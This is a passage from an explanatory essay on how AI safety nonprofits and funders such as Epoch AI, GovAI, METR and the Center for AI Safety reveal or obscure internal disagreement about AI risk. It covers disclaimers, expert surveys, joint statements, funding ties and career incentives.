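The critic in that discussion was Matthew Barnett, who worked at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on AI progress. He thought the expected benefits of AI outweighed its risks and that a global pause would barely reduce the danger. Readers could not have inferred these views from Epoch's charts of computing power.

Epoch publishes its opinion pieces separately from its data, in a newsletter called *Gradient Updates*, with a note that they represent only their authors' views. In March 2025, Barnett and his colleague Ege Erdil argued there that most of AI's economic value would come from automating ordinary work rather than research. The following month, they and Epoch co-founder Tamay Besiroglu launched Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

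Some people in AI safety felt betrayed. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that the launch seemed to confirm that Epoch's research was feeding directly into efforts to build more capable AI. Besiroglu defended the company by arguing that automation would create enormous abundance, and that people could be better off even if their wages fell, because they would have other income. This argument addresses concerns about jobs but not about losing control of the technology.

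In a 2025 online comment, Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote that the organization's managers had chosen not to discuss AI risk publicly, partly because they disagreed about it and so found it hard to write from a consensus. They also worried about alienating people sceptical of the risk, and thought the evidence fell below their usual standard. Sevilla said the staff included both very worried people and sceptics, and that the most outspoken tended to be sceptics. He warned that other managers might not endorse his account.

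Internal disagreement was therefore part of the reason Epoch had no house view on risk. The disclaimers were accurate, but a reader who treated the opinion pieces as a sample of staff views would probably have underestimated how worried the staff were.

The three departures don't show that Epoch's staff had split into two camps. People who disagree about AI risk can work together for years counting chips, and the founders of Mechanize may have left mainly because they saw a business opportunity.

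### GovAI and Coefficient Giving

Much like universities, GovAI labels its research posts as the views of their authors, not of the organization. The post analyzing Anthropic's 2026 scaling policy therefore doesn't commit other GovAI researchers to its conclusions, though people naturally cite it as GovAI's.

GovAI researchers measured agreement more directly in 2023, when Jonas Schuett and colleagues sent 92 experts 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed that companies should assess a model's risks before releasing it. Because 41 didn't reply, support among all 92 could have been from 54% to 99%. Still, readers could see how many experts agreed, which they can't do when a paper refers to a "growing consensus". A nonprofit could easily survey its own staff in the same way.

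Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is a harder case because it is a large funder, and a funder that pays for work on AI risk has taken a position even if its researchers add disclaimers. Carlsmith joined in 2019 and later led the team that investigated the "key beliefs" behind its choice of causes. He recalls an early summary of the hypotheses as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". The team wanted to explain its reasoning so that a thoughtful person who didn't trust the organization's staff or advisers could follow it, and then either be persuaded or explain where it went wrong.

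All four hypotheses favoured the spending that the organization was already considering, so the team risked gathering support for a conclusion it had started with. In a warm farewell, Carlsmith recalled an environment very supportive of genuine inquiry, but people whose projects lost funding might remember it differently.

Reports by Open Philanthropy's staff are evidence that it is open about disagreement. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra circulated a draft forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, but asked people not to share it widely, partly because its conclusions weren't yet the organization's "institutional view". In 2021, Joe Carlsmith estimated about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Open Philanthropy then published reviews of his report, in which one philosopher put the risk at 0.00002% and Nate Soares of MIRI put it above 77%. Carlsmith raised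 his own estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

The reviews show how much informed people disagreed, and why. But most of the reviewers were outsiders, so the reviews don't show how much the people deciding on grants disagreed. Grants reveal even less about disagreement than reports do, because two officials who put the risk at 2% and 50% could both approve the same million dollars.

### METR's margins of error

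METR publishes its uncertainty mainly as numbers. In 2025 it estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 could, about half the time, complete software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 17 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly one hour to four and a half hours. METR calculates such intervals by repeatedly resampling its tasks and results and measuring how much the estimate changes.

That interval measures how much the answer depends on which tasks METR happened to use, not how much its staff disagree. It would be equally wide whether everyone at METR held identical opinions about AI or half of them thought the tasks were too tidy to resemble real work.

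METR explains that kind of doubt in words. In another 2025 study, it randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each of 246 tasks done by 16 experienced open-source programmers. They took 19% longer when allowed to use the tools of that time, though they believed the tools had sped them up. METR listed conclusions that readers should not draw, including that AI failed to speed up most programmers. It also examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Listing several explanations lets colleagues who favour different ones publish together without pretending to agree, though readers can't see who favours which.

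In reviewing companies' risk reports, METR has disputed Anthropic's reasoning while accepting its conclusion. Readers can't tell whether METR's reviewers argued over that conclusion before accepting it.

### The one-sentence statement of 2023

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people first signed it, according to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023). They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Yann LeCun of Meta, who shared the award with them, didn't sign. The organizers checked signatures by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction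 Statement Press Release*.

The Center for AI Safety deliberately kept its *Statement on AI Risk* to one short sentence. HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* relays a New York Times interview in which the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that brevity would unite experts who might disagree on specifics. Some of the industry leaders who signed had previously voiced their concerns only in private. In the statement's introduction, the organizers wrote that people could find it difficult to raise the most severe risks, and that they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. Kuran's account of preference falsification also suggests making it widely known how many people privately share a view.

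To include so many people, the organizers left out almost everything signers might dispute. The sentence gives no probability, date or remedy. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it, and so could someone at MIRI who put it at 98%. People who wanted to halt the technology could sign alongside people who were building it.

People disagree again when they have to choose a remedy. In June 2026, two members of Congress released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called it the most serious AI safety bill yet, but reported that the safety community was divided over whether it was good enough.

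In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, explains why the institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence didn't define its terms as carefully as a law would. He argues that the wording of laws can wait until there is political will for a ban. He also invited company employees who feared a backlash to tell him privately that they would sign if a certain number of colleagues did.

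Such an offer can change who signs without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose six colleagues at a company would each sign only if the other five did. If an organizer asks them separately, nobody signs. If all six send Tegmark their conditions, he can add six names at once and nobody has to go first, but they must trust him with their names. If only five write to him, none of their names appears, and outsiders can't tell that company from one where nobody wanted to sign.

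### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a much more hostile text. Its signers accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build such AI first. They also accuse it of using safety branding to attract investors and staff, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that the company is "not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its "reckless attempt to amass power".

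*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24. They included Nate Soares of MIRI, the heads of several groups that campaign for a pause, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, quotes Hendrycks as saying that the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything". But Hendrycks thought they all recognized the danger of a company that convinces itself its own dominance is for the greater good.

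People with opposite views could sign because several of the phrases suit both.

| Phrase in the statement | How someone who wants stricter rules might read it | How someone who wants faster AI might read it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic "warns" that AI could escape human control | The warning is right, and Anthropic ignores it | The warning is exaggerated, and Anthropic doesn't act as if it were true |
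| "self-serving regulation" | Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills | Anthropic lobbied for rules that burden smaller rivals |
| "not a safe AI company" | Its models could cause a catastrophe | One company could control a vital technology |

The first row matters most. The signers attribute the warning about losing control to Anthropic and don't endorse it themselves, so the list isn't evidence that more than 1,000 people fear losing control of AI. It also isn't evidence that they consider Anthropic worse than OpenAI or agree on what Anthropic should do instead. They do share a charge of hypocrisy and a distrust of concentrated power. The phrase about regulation is the least informative. According to Constantin, the Center for AI Safety explains it by saying that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills, and some of the accelerationists might have welcomed that lobbying.

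"Quietly" is also hard to defend as a description of the scaling policy, since Anthropic announced the February change and explained it.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered the statement directly. At the stock exchange the next morning, Dario Amodei said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). He had answered similar charges from Nathan Calvin in October. In that reply, which Mowshowitz reprints in full, Amodei wrote that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size weren't harshly criticized "basically every day", and he defended Anthropic's strategy of raising the industry's standards from the frontier. Most of the statement's signers would probably reject that strategy, so listing Anthropic's safety measures wouldn't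 have satisfied them.

The list also shows little about the Center for AI Safety's own staff. The centre's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says that it "joined" a coalition in signing the statement, but Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote in the centre's newsletter that it had led the statement. Both can be true, though a reader of the press release might not realize that the centre organized the coalition it was joining. Of the 92 people shown on the statement's website, only Hendrycks gave the centre as his affiliation. His colleagues may all have agreed with him, or some may have thought the attack unfair, and neither the website nor the press release shows which.

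None of the statement's 92 signatories listed a current job at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The heads of METR, GovAI and Epoch AI didn't sign it. They may have disagreed with it, or they may have wanted to stay on good terms with a company whose models they study.

### Money, careers and reputation

Nonprofit staff often depend on a few donors for their jobs, though they don't usually hold shares that could lose value if they criticize their employer. Coefficient Giving has funded Epoch AI, GovAI and the Center for AI Safety. Sevilla wrote that Epoch had complete editorial control and had turned down topics suggested by the funder's staff. Some critics doubt that the wider field has as much freedom, and complain that several people who helped found it could no longer get the funder's money. Rejected applicants have an obvious reason to suspect bias, but hearing such complaints may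 make a researcher more careful, whether or not the complaints are fair.

Funding also connects nonprofits to the companies they assess. Dustin Moskovitz, the main source of Coefficient Giving's funds, and Jaan Tallinn, who supports many safety nonprofits, were early investors in Anthropic. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems Epoch created to test AI. Epoch's contract prevented it from disclosing the funding until about the time OpenAI announced its results in December 2024, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about it. Besiroglu, then at Epoch, admitted that Epoch should have been more transparent. METR doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it still depends on them for early access to models.

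People also move between nonprofits and companies. Carlsmith and Holden Karnofsky both went from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. Karnofsky co-founded the funder and is married to Anthropic's president. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, came from OpenAI. Such people know which questions to ask a company, but a researcher who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason to phrase criticism of it gently.

A nonprofit researcher who has come to think the danger is small may, by contrast, stay quiet to protect their reputation, especially at an organization like Conjecture, where nobody in the staff poll put the risk below 10%. Many people in AI safety know each other socially as well as professionally, and the reaction to Mechanize showed how quickly they may turn on colleagues who seem to be speeding up AI.

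Nonprofits produce few leaks and lawsuits, and reporters are much less interested in their disputes than in OpenAI's. Their small size also makes public silence weaker evidence that staff agree. If half the staff of a 30-person nonprofit disagree with its position, and each of the 15 has a 2% chance of saying so publicly, there is a 74% chance that nobody will. At a company of 4,500 people, the same rates would produce about 45 public critics.
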